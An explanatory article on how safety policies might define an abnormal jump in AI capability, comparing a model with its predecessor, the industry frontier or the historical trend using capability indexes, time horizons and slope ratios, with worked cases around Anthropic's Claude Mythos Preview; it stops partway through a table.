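# Defining an abnormal jump in AI capability: the previous model, the industry frontier or the historical trend

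## What it means to call a capability gain abnormal

An abnormal jump in AI capability is a gain that is larger or faster than expected, judged against some reference. The reference can be the developer's previous model, the best model any company has, or a projection of the past trend. The choice matters because some safety policies, and some proposed bans on AI systems improving AI systems, apply only when capability rises unusually fast, so anyone applying them first has to decide what pace is usual.

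### Why a rule would need the line

AI companies already use AI throughout their research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes that research as a pipeline in which people come up with ideas and rank them, design experiments (mostly by writing code and assembling data), run them and analyze the results. AI can help at every stage, and by early 2026 it was generating half of the new code at Google. Automation comes in degrees, from a chatbot that suggests hypotheses to teams of AI agents that carry out the whole pipeline. There is no obvious point on that range at which a ban should start, and banning all of it would outlaw coding assistants.

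People worry about an extreme case in which AI systems find improvements that produce better AI systems, which find further improvements. A rule-writer can try to detect this by measuring how much of the research AI does. Chan and colleagues propose metrics for this, such as how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes to capital instead of labor. The other approach is to measure how fast the models improve, regardless of how the research is done. One advantage is that outsiders can test a released model but cannot read a company's research logs. Another is that much of the feared harm comes from speed, since retraining workers or writing sensible regulation takes about as long as it ever did, however fast the research goes.

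The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is an example of the second approach. It sets a threshold for AI that automates research, and one of the two ways to meet it is a marked acceleration of AI progress over a baseline. In April 2026 Anthropic issued a clearer definition after readers pointed out that its language on the rate of progress could be misunderstood. Legislators would also find such a definition hard to write. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) names "what counts as AI-driven self-improvement" as a question that regulators of the leading laboratories have yet to answer.

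### The capability index

No single test can measure the size of capability gains for long. Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. Once the leading models all score near the top, their scores no longer show which is more capable. A capability index avoids this problem by combining results from many benchmarks into a single score for a model's general ability. Epoch AI publishes one called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

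The method comes from educational and psychological testing. Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* describes a family of models that place people and test questions on one continuum that nobody can observe directly. Able people sit high on it and so do hard questions, and the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between the two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind ECI, put AI models in the place of people and whole benchmarks in the place of questions. Their equation is short:

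expected score = σ(a × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a = 1, a model one unit higher should score 73%, and two units higher 88%. Beyond that, each further unit of capability adds less to the score, which is called saturation.

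Nobody can observe C or D, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known results together. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method works because some models have results on more than one benchmark. Suppose an old model and a middling one both have results on an easy test, and the middling one and a new one both have results on a hard test. The middling model links the two tests, so the old and new models can be placed on one scale even though they have no test in common.

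The equation doesn't fix the scale's zero point or unit. For example, adding ten to every C and every D leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI fixed both by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (2025) at 150. Scores are therefore meaningful only relative to one another. Differences between them can be interpreted, and ratios of differences are safer still because they don't depend on the unit. Epoch AI lists a version of GPT-5 mini at 142, with 78% on a set of mock competition problems in mathematics and 19% on the much harder FrontierMath. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports top scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

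Anthropic computes its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), called AECI, using the same method but adding its internal benchmarks. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, AECI first appeared in Anthropic's published model documentation with Claude Mythos Preview. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* reports that AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models and benchmarks appear in both the internal and public data, so the two scales are only weakly linked, and a score of 160 on one is not equivalent to 160 on the other.

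A rule that refers to "the previous model's score" has to specify an edition of the index, because both the data and the method change. Epoch AI fits all the data jointly, so new results can move the score of an old model that nobody has retested. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) also replaced the original fit with one that gives better-justified uncertainty estimates.

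A single number also hides how a model's ability varies across tasks. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models scored above the equation's prediction on a coding benchmark and below it on one that involves images. The choice of benchmarks therefore affects which developers seem to be progressing quickly. Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests.

The subtlest of the three is the claim that the scale is linear, so that in theory a rise from 140 to 150 is as impressive as one from 100 to 110. This follows from the form of the equation, and no experiment has independently established it. A different equation could stretch the upper end of the scale and bend a trend that now looks straight.

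### The time horizon

The other common scale, the time horizon, uses a more tangible unit, human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and estimated how long each takes a person with the relevant skills. The shortest take seconds. Fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a financial testing tool with custom graphics-chip code takes eight hours. They then ran AI models on the same tasks and fitted an S-shaped curve to each model's chance of success as the tasks got longer. A model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to 50%.

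Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes. This figure measures how long the tasks take people, not how long the model runs, and it does not mean the model can reliably do 50-minute jobs. Kwa and colleagues also computed the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time, which was roughly a fifth as long.

Between 2019 and 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months. At that rate, a horizon that starts at one hour grows by one hour in the first seven months, two in the next seven and four in the seven after that. On an ordinary axis the curve keeps getting steeper, and each new model looks like a bigger leap than the last even though the doubling time has not changed. METR and Epoch AI therefore use the logarithm of the time horizon, which makes the step from one hour to two as long as the step from ten to twenty.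 On this scale, steady doubling is a straight line, which bends only if the doubling time changes.

The two scales roughly agree. Ho and colleagues found a close straight-line relation between their capability scores and the logarithm of the time horizon (an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). When ECI launched, Epoch AI equated five points with about one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a gain of 15 points a year corresponds to three doublings a year, or an eightfold increase in the horizon.

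### Level shifts, slope changes and years of progress

On either scale, progress can depart from a straight line in two ways. In a level shift, scores jump once and then climb at the old pace, on a higher line parallel to the first. In a slope change, nothing jumps, but the climb is steeper (or shallower) from then on. A trend break is a date T at which one or both occur. If scores rise by b points a year before T, a line that allows for both is:

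before T: score = A + b × t

from T on: score = A + b × t + L + c × (t − T)

The level shift is L, and the slope change is c. The slope ratio compares the pace after the break with the pace before it:

slope ratio = (b + c) / b

A one-time shift in level and a lasting change in pace can look identical for a while. If a trend is 15 points a year, a level shift of 5 points puts models 5 points above the old line and leaves them there. A doubling of the pace to 30 points a year also puts models 5 points above the old line after four months. A regulator who tests one model at that moment cannot tell which change has occurred. Eight months later, the gap is still 5 points after the level shift, but it is 15 points and growing after the change in pace.

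Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, arrived in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared them with non-reasoning models and, on three of four measures, found both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep.

A fit to only the best scores over time, ignoring the type of model, gives a lower ratio. Ho and colleagues found a rise of 0.352 a year before April 2024 and 0.689 a year after it, in the paper's original units, for a slope ratio of about 1.95. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives a similar figure for ECI, with progress 90% faster after the same month. For time horizons, the slope ratio is the old doubling time divided by the new one. Kwa and colleagues thought the doubling time might have fallen from seven months to four in 2024, in which case the ratio would be 1.75.

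A slope ratio describes a pace and needs enough models on both sides of the break to fit two lines. For a single release, it is simpler to convert the gain into time:

years of progress = gain in score / yearly gain in the baseline period

The baseline period is the span of past years whose pace counts as normal. A gain of 30 points is two years of progress if the baseline pace is 15 points a year, and three years if it is 10. Anthropic also measures gains against a normal pace in its policy. In its example, a normal year multiplies both computing power and the efficiency of algorithms by three, for a ninefold gain overall. Two years of progress is then an 81-fold gain, because yearly gains compound. Doubling nine instead would give 18 and set the bar far too low.

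### One release, three verdicts

An invented case shows how much the size of a gain depends on the reference. A year ago, a developer released a model that scored 134 on a capability index, when the frontier, the highest score any developer had reached, was 140. Frontier scores have been rising by 15 points a year, so the trend predicts 155 today. The best rival model now scores 153, and the developer releases a new model that scores 156.

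| Reference | Its score | Gain of the new model | Gain in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's previous model, a year old | 134 | 22 points | 1.5 years |
| The frontier before the release | 153 | 3 points | 0.2 years (2.4 months) |
| The trend's prediction for today | 155 | 1 point | 0.07 years (under a month) |

The model's score is 156 in every row. Compared with its predecessor, the model made about a year and a half of progress in one year, which looks abnormal. The same score is a modest new record compared with the frontier, and it is almost exactly what anyone would have forecast from the trend.

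The predecessor is a year old, while the other two references are current, so a fair comparison subtracts the 15 points of progress expected in a normal year. That leaves an excess of 7 points, or 5.6 months of progress, which is still by far the most alarming of the three results. Of the full 22-point gain, 15 points are a year of ordinary progress, 6 are the distance by which the developer trailed the frontier a year ago, and 1 is new. Whether the 6 points of catching up should worry a regulator depends on what the rule is for. The rule exists to catch a company that closes the gap because AI has taken over its research. The index gives the same score to a company that closes it by copying known methods, which adds little to what AI can do in the world.

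### Speed and cause

A deviation from a reference does not by itself show that AI caused it. A developer can beat any of the three references by buying more chips, hiring more people, having a good idea or training toward the tests. Ho and colleagues link the 2024 break, which had a slope ratio near two, to reasoning models. Epoch AI adds that several changes arrived within the same few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and more computing power used for each answer. Neither attributes the break to AI systems doing the research. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* reports that Anthropic credited its human researchers when AECI bent upward with Claude Mythos Preview.

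Anthropic's policy therefore makes cause a separate condition. Faster progress counts toward the threshold only if automation, rather than extra staff, computing power or general productivity, plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that progress there had sped up, also treats the cause as a separate question with its own evidence.

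The inference also fails in the other direction, because AI may have contributed a great deal to a model that lands exactly on the trend. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) points out that research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, so a company needs more and more labor to keep the same pace. If AI supplies that labor, progress stays on trend while AI does a growing share of the work.

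AI also speeds up capability progress much less than it speeds up researchers. Progress depends on training compute as well as better methods, and finding better methods takes experiments as well as people. For capability to rise twice as fast, on Cotra's rough assumptions, AI would have to speed up the discovery of methods two to three times and researchers about four to nine times. A company could therefore rely heavily on AI for its research well before its models moved far from the historical trend.

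## Comparing a model with its developer's previous model

The developer's previous model is the easiest reference to use. The company already has the old model and its test results, so it needs no data from competitors and no forecast of how fast AI should improve. The predecessor gain is the difference between the two scores:

predecessor gain = score of the new model − score of the previous model

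Both models' scores must come from the same edition of the same capability index. The previous model is the last one the developer released before the new one, whatever its size or price.

### Gain per release, per month, per family and per unit of compute

Measuring the gain per release ignores the time between releases. A developer that improves by 15 points a year and releases a model every four months gains 5 points per release. If it speeds up to 30 points a year and releases a model every two months, it still gains 5 points per release. If an abnormal jump is defined as a gain of 6 points or more, none of these releases would count, although the developer's rate of progress has doubled.

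Dividing the gain by the months between the two releases solves this problem but makes the result noisier. Before April 2026, Anthropic's models were improving by a little over 2 points on AECI every two months. Anthropic's 95% interval for the score of Claude Mythos 5, its June 2026 model, is 8 points wide. When two models are released close together, progress can therefore look very fast, or absent, by chance.

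A third variant compares models only within one family. Anthropic sells Claude models in several families, including Sonnet, the larger Opus and, since April 2026, the more capable and more expensive Mythos. Comparing each Opus model with the previous Opus model keeps size and price roughly constant, so more of the gain reflects better methods. However, the developer decides which family a model belongs to and can change how it assigns them.

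The last variant divides the gain by the number of times effective compute has doubled. Effective compute is the computing power a developer would have needed to train the same model with the methods of some earlier date. If a company doubles its computing power and its methods become three times as efficient, effective compute rises sixfold. In the normal year that Anthropic's policy uses as an example, it rises ninefold, or about 3.2 doublings. If the index rises by 15 points in that year, the gain is about 4.7 points per doubling. A developer that buys far more chips than usual will have a large gain per month but an ordinary gain per doubling.

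Better research also raises effective compute, which includes gains from more efficient methods. If AI systems found a year's worth of better methods in a month, the score and the effective compute would both jump, so the gain per doubling of effective compute would look normal. A rule meant to detect AI-driven research would work better if it used the gain per doubling of physical computing power.

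### Anthropic's fourfold rule

Anthropic used to rely on effective compute to decide when to test its models for dangerous capabilities. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required new tests after every fourfold rise, even in the middle of a training run. It also required them every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. A revision in October 2024 required a full assessment of any model "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed. Anthropic defined this as either a fourfold rise in effective compute, judged by automated tests in the risky areas, or six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements.

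In a normal year of ninefold growth, effective compute takes about seven and a half months to rise fourfold. At twice that pace, it takes just under four months. The rule made testing keep up with progress, but a fourfold rise did not indicate anything abnormal.

Anthropic compared each model with the last one it had tested, which was not necessarily the last one it had released. Several small improvements since that test therefore counted the same as one large improvement of the same total size.

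Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, still compares a new model with ones Anthropic has already assessed, but it replaces the multiple with the company's own judgment of how large a difference is significant. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026), the report it published with that model, a new analysis is due when a model is "significantly more capable" than those in the last Risk Report, the company's periodic assessment of the dangers its models pose. In practice, Anthropic applies its conclusions about a stronger model to weaker ones. When it released Opus 4.8, for example, it did not repeat the analysis, because the model was less capable than Mythos Preview.

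### Cases that strain the definition

A developer can release a 12-point improvement as four models that gain 3 points each. It may not be trying to evade anything, since companies often release small updates. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* gives that model 157 points on the public ECI and gives Opus 4.6, released ten weeks earlier, 156. On AECI, Anthropic put Opus 4.8 1.4 points above Opus 4.7. A rule can account for these small steps by adding up all gains since the last full assessment, as the fourfold rule did.

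A rule can also use one old model as a permanent reference. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 mentions a commitment covering "all future frontier models exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities". A fixed reference captures gains that build up over several small releases. But once ordinary progress has made every new flagship model more capable than Opus 4.5, exceeding it no longer indicates how fast capabilities are improving.

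Skipping a generation has the opposite effect. If a developer cancels one model and waits for the next, its next release will show a double gain, and only the gain per month will look ordinary. Thresholds measured in model generations, such as OpenAI's, have the same problem.

It is harder to account for a company that is catching up with its rivals. Every variant of the predecessor gain uses only the company's own data, so none can distinguish copying rivals' methods from making a real advance.

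The first model in a new, larger class has no predecessor of its own size. Comparing it with a model from the next class down mixes the effect of size with the effect of better research, but if the regulator makes no comparison at all, the rule won't cover the company's most capable model. Comparing models only within a family can also cause false alarms later. Anthropic scored Opus 5 at 162.1, which was 6 or 7 points above its published score for Opus 4.8, but the company already had Mythos 5, which scored 161.3.

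Developers also have models they have not released. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) describes a public release that was weaker than a model selected companies already had. Opus 4.7 is an improvement if the reference is Opus 4.6, but a drop of about 4 AECI points if the reference is Mythos Preview.

The measured gain over a previous model also depends on which of its checkpoints, the versions saved during training, is used for comparison. In June 2026 METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and compared it with an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 generally did better, and METR judged the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. Anthropic compared Mythos 5 with the highest-scoring checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which gives the smallest possible gain.

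The choice of dates also matters. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* includes a chart that marks internal access to Mythos Preview separately from its release. On September 23, METR recorded its observations on a snapshot of Mythos 5.2, which it thought was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It published the observations on November 9. A rule that measures gain per month must specify whether to count from the end of training, the first internal use or the release. Otherwise a developer can lower its monthly gain by holding back a finished model.

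A company's first model has no predecessor. A rule that set its gain to zero would exempt every newcomer, even one founded by researchers who just left a leading laboratory, while counting its whole score as a gain would flag every newcomer, however weak. If the company built on another developer's downloadable model, that model is a sensible reference. Otherwise the rule needs some other reference from outside the company.

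### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, and announced Claude Mythos Preview two months later, on April 7. It gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On Anthropic's chart, Opus 4.6 scores about 153 AECI points and Mythos Preview about 161. Earlier Claude models had been gaining between 15 and 16 points a year, a rate at which this gain of roughly 8 points would have taken about six months.

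Anthropic first reported a slope ratio in the system card for this model. The company used the best-scoring configuration of each Claude model and dropped every model that did not set a new company record. It then fitted a line to each side of a break, placing the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn. The slope ratios ranged from 1.86 to about 4.3.

| Break set at | Pace before, AECI points a year | Pace after, AECI points a year | Slope ratio |
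|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The pace before the break is nearly the same in both fits, so almost all of the difference comes from the later line. With the break at Opus 4.6, that line is fitted to only Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so its slope is little more than the gain from one model to the next, expressed as a yearly rate. Setting the break at Opus 4.5 adds one more model and cuts the ratio by more than half. The higher slope, 67.4 points a year, would give a gain of 11 points in two months, while the chart shows 8, but that difference is within the uncertainty of the scores.

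That uncertainty was large because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model well. Anthropic was most worried about the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could have made the model look stronger or weaker. In its checks, which included removing groups of benchmarks and models, the upward bend remained but its size changed a lot.

Mythos Preview's score also differs between editions of the index. It was about 161 in April, 158.3 in the Opus 4.8 system card, which used a smaller set of benchmarks, and 158.9 in the Mythos 5 system card. Mythos 5 scored 161.3, a gain of 2.4 points within the same edition but almost no gain over the April figure.

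### Opus 4.7 and the old line

Opus 4.7, released nine days after Mythos Preview, provided a partial test of whether all of Anthropic's research had sped up. If it had, an ordinary Opus model finished at about the same time should also have been above the old trend. Anthropic fitted a line to eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 and got a slope of 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was about 1 point above this line, within the margin of error, while Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it. The 5.8-point difference is consistent with the raw gain, since the line rises by 2.3 points in two months and the two add up to 8.1.

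Opus 4.7 did not affect the slope ratio because it scored below Mythos Preview, and Anthropic calculates the ratio using only record-setting models. A run of ordinary models could therefore follow an outlier without lowering the ratio.

The test has weaknesses. Nine days was little time for Mythos Preview to speed up the work on Opus 4.7, even if Anthropic's staff had been using it internally for a while. Anthropic had also experimented with reducing Opus 4.7's hacking skills during training, which may have lowered its score slightly.

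Mythos 5 provided a better test nine weeks later. It scored 2.4 points above Mythos Preview, which is almost exactly the old pace. Anthropic concluded that the Mythos Preview jump had raised the trend line once without changing its slope, though the error bars on both scores are wider than the gain between them.

### What caused the jump

The simplest explanation is that Mythos Preview was a bigger model. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, noted that it cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests that it was about five times larger. He thought Anthropic might have increased its training compute by an unusual amount, which brings future capabilities forward but cannot be repeated at the same rate. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thought this view was supported by the fact that Opus 4.7 fell on the old trend line, and treated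 the gap between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview as a rough measure of how much the extra size had improved capabilities.

If Mythos Preview had five times the effective compute of Opus 4.6, and a ninefold rise normally brings 15 points, a rough calculation gives an expected gain of about 11 points. The actual gain of 8 would then be unremarkable. But price is weak evidence of a model's size, and size does not determine how much training it received. Opus 5 is also evidence that size is not the whole explanation, because it was the first Opus model to score well above the old line.

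Anthropic may also have been catching up with OpenAI, whose March 2026 model scored 160 on the public ECI, compared with 156 for Opus 4.6. Todd considered both this explanation and chance, since a single model is weak evidence of a trend. Tuning to the benchmarks could also have contributed, since most of the benchmarks in AECI are Anthropic's own. Anthropic acknowledged that using the benchmarks it regularly tracks has a selection effect.

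Anthropic itself attributed the jump to a research advance by people. The staff involved confirmed in interviews with the company that they had made the identifiable gains without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to support in public because the details were commercially sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information.

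It had three further reasons for ruling out a doubling of progress caused by AI:

- Any speed-up visible in Mythos Preview's score would be the work of the models that came before it, so it could not show what Mythos Preview itself would do for research.
- Technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that overall progress would still less than double, and that doubling it would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.
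- In the first weeks of internal use, staff credited the model with several major research contributions. On closer inspection these turned out to be smaller than they had seemed, and some were competent execution of a person's idea.

Todd was even more skeptical of the productivity figure. He cited an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, that the true gain was about 1.6-fold. Todd calculated that this would make progress about 1.2 times as fast. Neither estimate comes close to explaining a step at three times the usual pace, especially since the models that helped build Mythos Preview were weaker than it.

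Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross the company's threshold for automated AI research, but said it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. It relied mainly on its staff's daily experience with the model, which did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, and secondarily on the capability index.

### Whether the jump appeared on public scores

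Some observers said there was nothing to explain. When Todd wrote, Epoch AI had not published a score for Mythos Preview, so outsiders estimated one by converting Anthropic's figures to the public scale. They got about 161, in line with the industry's trend since 2024. Todd had heard that even this was slightly too high. Anthropic had apparently assigned 130 points to the later of two models named Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the public index assigns 130 to the earlier one, and this inflated Anthropic's other figures.

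A reader of Todd's article pointed out that the public and private indexes could not conflict, because the public estimate was only Anthropic's data converted to another scale. They seemed to conflict because they compared Mythos Preview with different models. Anthropic had compared it with earlier Claude models, while the converted chart placed it among models from OpenAI and Google, some of which had been ahead of Claude.

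The choice of benchmarks may also matter. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's index gives more weight to coding and many-step tasks, while mathematics largely determines the top scores on the public index. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a separate index and found that Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. In *How good is Mythos?*, pointestimate found that evidence on hacking skills was compatible both with a model exactly on trend and with one several months ahead.

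### Where this reference works and where it fails

Comparison with the previous model works best for sudden changes in a specific ability. Anthropic tested whether its models could turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. According to figures thezvi quotes, Opus 4.6 fully succeeded in 0.8% of attempts, Opus 4.7 in 1.2% and Mythos Preview in 72%. This comparison is enough to show that Mythos Preview needs new safeguards, even without a trend line or a rival's data. A general index would average such a jump with many smaller changes, so a rule should be based on the gain in each dangerous ability separately.

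Comparing a model with its developer's previous model is a poor test for acceleration. It gives false alarms when a company catches up with competitors, skips a generation or builds a larger model, and it can miss a real doubling in the pace of progress if releases become smaller and more frequent. Measuring from the last assessed model captures gains that build up over several small releases, and dividing the gain by the time elapsed corrects for the frequency of releases. Neither adjustment shows a regulator whether the rest of the industry has advanced as much.

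As Anthropic pointed out about Mythos Preview, a new model's gain reflects help from earlier models. If AI did cause an abnormal gain, the model responsible is one the company has been using for months, and a rule that restricts only the new model lets the company keep using the earlier one.

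## Comparing a model with the best models in the industry

The best model from any other company gives a regulator an outside comparison. The gain over the frontier is the difference between its score and the new model's:

gain over the frontier = score of the new model − best score of any other developer at that date

The developer's own earlier models don't count. If they did, the calculation for a company that already held the record would turn back into a comparison with its previous model. Dividing by the frontier's usual pace converts the gain into time:

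months of lead = 12 × gain over the frontier / yearly rise of the frontier

According to Epoch AI, the frontier on the public ECI has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gain of 7 points corresponds to a lead of six months. The table shows this conversion for four models from Epoch AI's data, which run to mid-August 2026.

| Model | Gain over its developer's previous best | Gain over the best rival | Lead at 14 points a year | Time until a rival matched it |
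|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI, December 2024) | 6.0 points | 7.5 points | 6.4 months | 3.4 months |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI, April 2026) | 3.2 points | 5.8 points | 5.0 months | 1.5 months |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic, June 2026) | 4.8 points | 0.8 points | 0.7 months | More than 2 months |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, July 2026) | 6.3 points | −5.2 points | 4.4 months behind | Already behind |

A model's real lead is arguably the time a rival takes to catch up, but nobody knows that time on the day of release. The calculated lead was almost twice as long as the time rivals actually took for o1, and more than three times as long for GPT-5.5 Pro, because rivals already had their next models in training.

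Converting a lead from points to months also depends on which pace of progress counts as usual. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, came out in September 2024 and beat the best rival by 6.6 points. Non-reasoning models had been improving by about 6 points a year, so the lead equaled 13 months of progress at that pace, but less than six months at the faster pace that followed. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, matched o1-mini in just over four months.

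A small lead means little when scores are uncertain. Fable 5's lead of 0.8 points is far smaller than the uncertainty in its score, for which Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. A model's lead can also depend as much on when it is released as on how good it is. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 both came out on February 5, 2026. GPT-5.3 Codex was 3.2 points above the best rival model available the day before, but only 1.2 points above Claude Opus 4.6.

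### Released and unreleased models

The public frontier is the best score among models that customers can use. The internal frontier also includes models that companies have built but not released. Mythos Preview falls somewhere between the two because Anthropic offered it only to selected partners. Including it in the frontier changes whether several models released that spring count as abnormal jumps.

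GPT-5.5 Pro was five months ahead of Opus 4.7, the best rival on general sale, when OpenAI released it on April 23. But Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview 16 days earlier, and outsiders estimated its score at about 161 on the public scale. GPT-5.5 Pro was only 0.7 points ahead of that estimate, a lead of less than three weeks.

Withholding a model also makes its developer look slower. In mid-April, OpenAI's best model scored 158.6, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 155.9, and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld, scored about 161. Anthropic was two months behind OpenAI when counting only public models, but two months ahead with Mythos Preview included.

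Mowshowitz (2026), in the thezvi blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought the same problem affected the evidence on Anthropic's pace. Anthropic's public models alone could support its conclusion that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump, but he thought the internal models it showed METR ruled this out. Adding the internal models raised the estimated slope ratio from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

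Unreleased models have no release date, so a rule needs another way to date them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used the day most Anthropic employees got access. This works for one company's history but can mislead when comparing companies. Suppose every developer uses its models internally for three months before releasing them. A regulator who inspects one company and knows only the others' public models will credit that company with an extra 3.5 points, although it is no further ahead than before. A fair comparison of internal models requires the same access to every developer.

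### Laggards, leaders and a shared speed-up

Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 6.3 points more than the company's previous best model, which was three months old. That is a rate of about 27 points a year, nearly twice the usual pace of the frontier. But OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had already passed K3's score in March. If a rule is meant to give society time to prepare for new abilities, K3 is no cause for alarm, because those abilities had been on the market for four months.

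A rule meant to detect AI-run research could miss much of it by comparing models with the industry frontier. If a company trails the frontier by a year, or 14 points, and then hands its research to AI systems that double its pace to 28 points a year, it closes the gap at 14 points a year and takes a full year to catch up. Until then, its gain over the frontier is negative.

The leading company has the opposite problem, because no company is ahead of it to show what progress is normal at the frontier. If it has a steady lead, it shows a positive gain over its rivals on every release without speeding up. GPT-5.5 Pro was 5.8 points above the best rival on sale, but OpenAI's previous model was already 2.6 points above that rival. Subtracting that earlier lead leaves 3.2 points, which is the gain over OpenAI's previous model.

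A regulator could instead check whether the leader's advantage is growing. *AI in 2025*, a review of that year, describes a well-known scenario in which the leader's better training data and algorithms compound and widen its lead over the runners-up. But in 2025, OpenAI and several rivals clustered around the same level, which the review takes as weak evidence that AI-driven research had not yet arrived. The evidence is weak because competitors can copy methods and hire each other's staff, so a leader that has accelerated may speed up its rivals too and never gain much of a lead.

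This comparison barely detects a speedup shared by the whole industry. Between March 2025 and June 2026, eleven models set new records on the public ECI and the frontier rose by about 20 points, but none of the eleven beat the best rival on general sale by more than 5.8 points. A rule with a threshold of 6 points would have flagged o1-mini and o1 in late 2024 but no later models, although progress stayed more than twice as fast as before. Such a rule can detect the first company to use a powerful new method, but it stops working once other companies adopt the method.

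### Epoch AI's trend for the frontier

Epoch AI compared the frontier with its own past to look for a shared speed-up. It fitted one line to ten non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and another to thirteen reasoning models, from o1-mini to Fable 5. Each model had the highest score of its type when it came out. The non-reasoning line rises by 6 points a year and the reasoning line by 14. The reasoning line also started 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line on the day OpenAI released o1-mini.

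The date of the change is less certain. When Epoch AI ignored model type, it found a break in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. Time horizons showed a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024.

Since then the public frontier has stayed close to the reasoning line. The line predicts 164.5 for mid-August 2026, and the best score in the data was 162.5, which is low but within the 90% prediction interval. GPT-6 Astra, in use by October, scored 166, against a prediction of about 167 for that month. So the public frontier shows no second acceleration in 2026, the year METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled.

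### Did Anthropic's speed-up arrive late?

The blogger nostalgebraist proposed an explanation in a November 2026 post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The frontier's pace roughly doubled in 2024 and has been steady since. Looking at each company separately, nostalgebraist found that this acceleration came from OpenAI, which then held the record so often that its trend and the frontier's became almost the same. Anthropic's pace showed no such change in 2024 but roughly doubled in late 2025, and the change is visible in public scores.

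Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either company sped up. After both had doubled their pace, Anthropic was again slightly faster, so it caught up and took the lead. If AI assistance had doubled progress on top of the earlier doubling, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as before 2024, but it isn't, because each company sped up only once. Nostalgebraist therefore suggested that the second break might be a delayed repeat of the first, with large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning speeding up Anthropic in 2025 as it had OpenAI a year earlier.

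No one had credited AI coding agents with the 2024 break, because the agents were not yet good enough. In an earlier comment on the Alignment Forum, Popst estimated that the acceleration in ECI came at least 18 months before coding tools gave researchers real help.

Epoch AI's data make it possible to check the argument. The table gives the average pace between selected record-setting models from each company.

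| Company | From | To | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o (August 2024) | o1 (December 2024) | 37 |
| OpenAI | o1 (December 2024) | GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) | 9 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) | GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 21 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 (July 2023) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 11 |
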